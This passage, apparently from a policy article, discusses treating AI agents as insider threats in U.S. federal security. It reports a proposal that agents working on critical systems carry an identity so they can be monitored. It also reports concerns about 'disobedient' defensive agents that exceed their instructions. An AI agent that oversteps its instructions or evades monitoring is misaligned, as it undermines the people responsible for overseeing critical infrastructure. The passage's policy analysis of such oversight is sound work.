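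The federal government could adopt the insider model in its lists without deciding whether an agent has goals. Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS proposed requiring agents that deal with critical systems to carry an identity, so that defenders can monitor them and share warnings. This would help against both a criminal's agent and a disobedient one. The need is growing because the government is also promoting agents as a defense. O'Brien warned that putting them into federal networks and critical infrastructure creates new alignment and control problems. Executive Order 14409, which helps hospitals and utilities obtain such tools, has no category for a defensive agent that exceeds its instructions.
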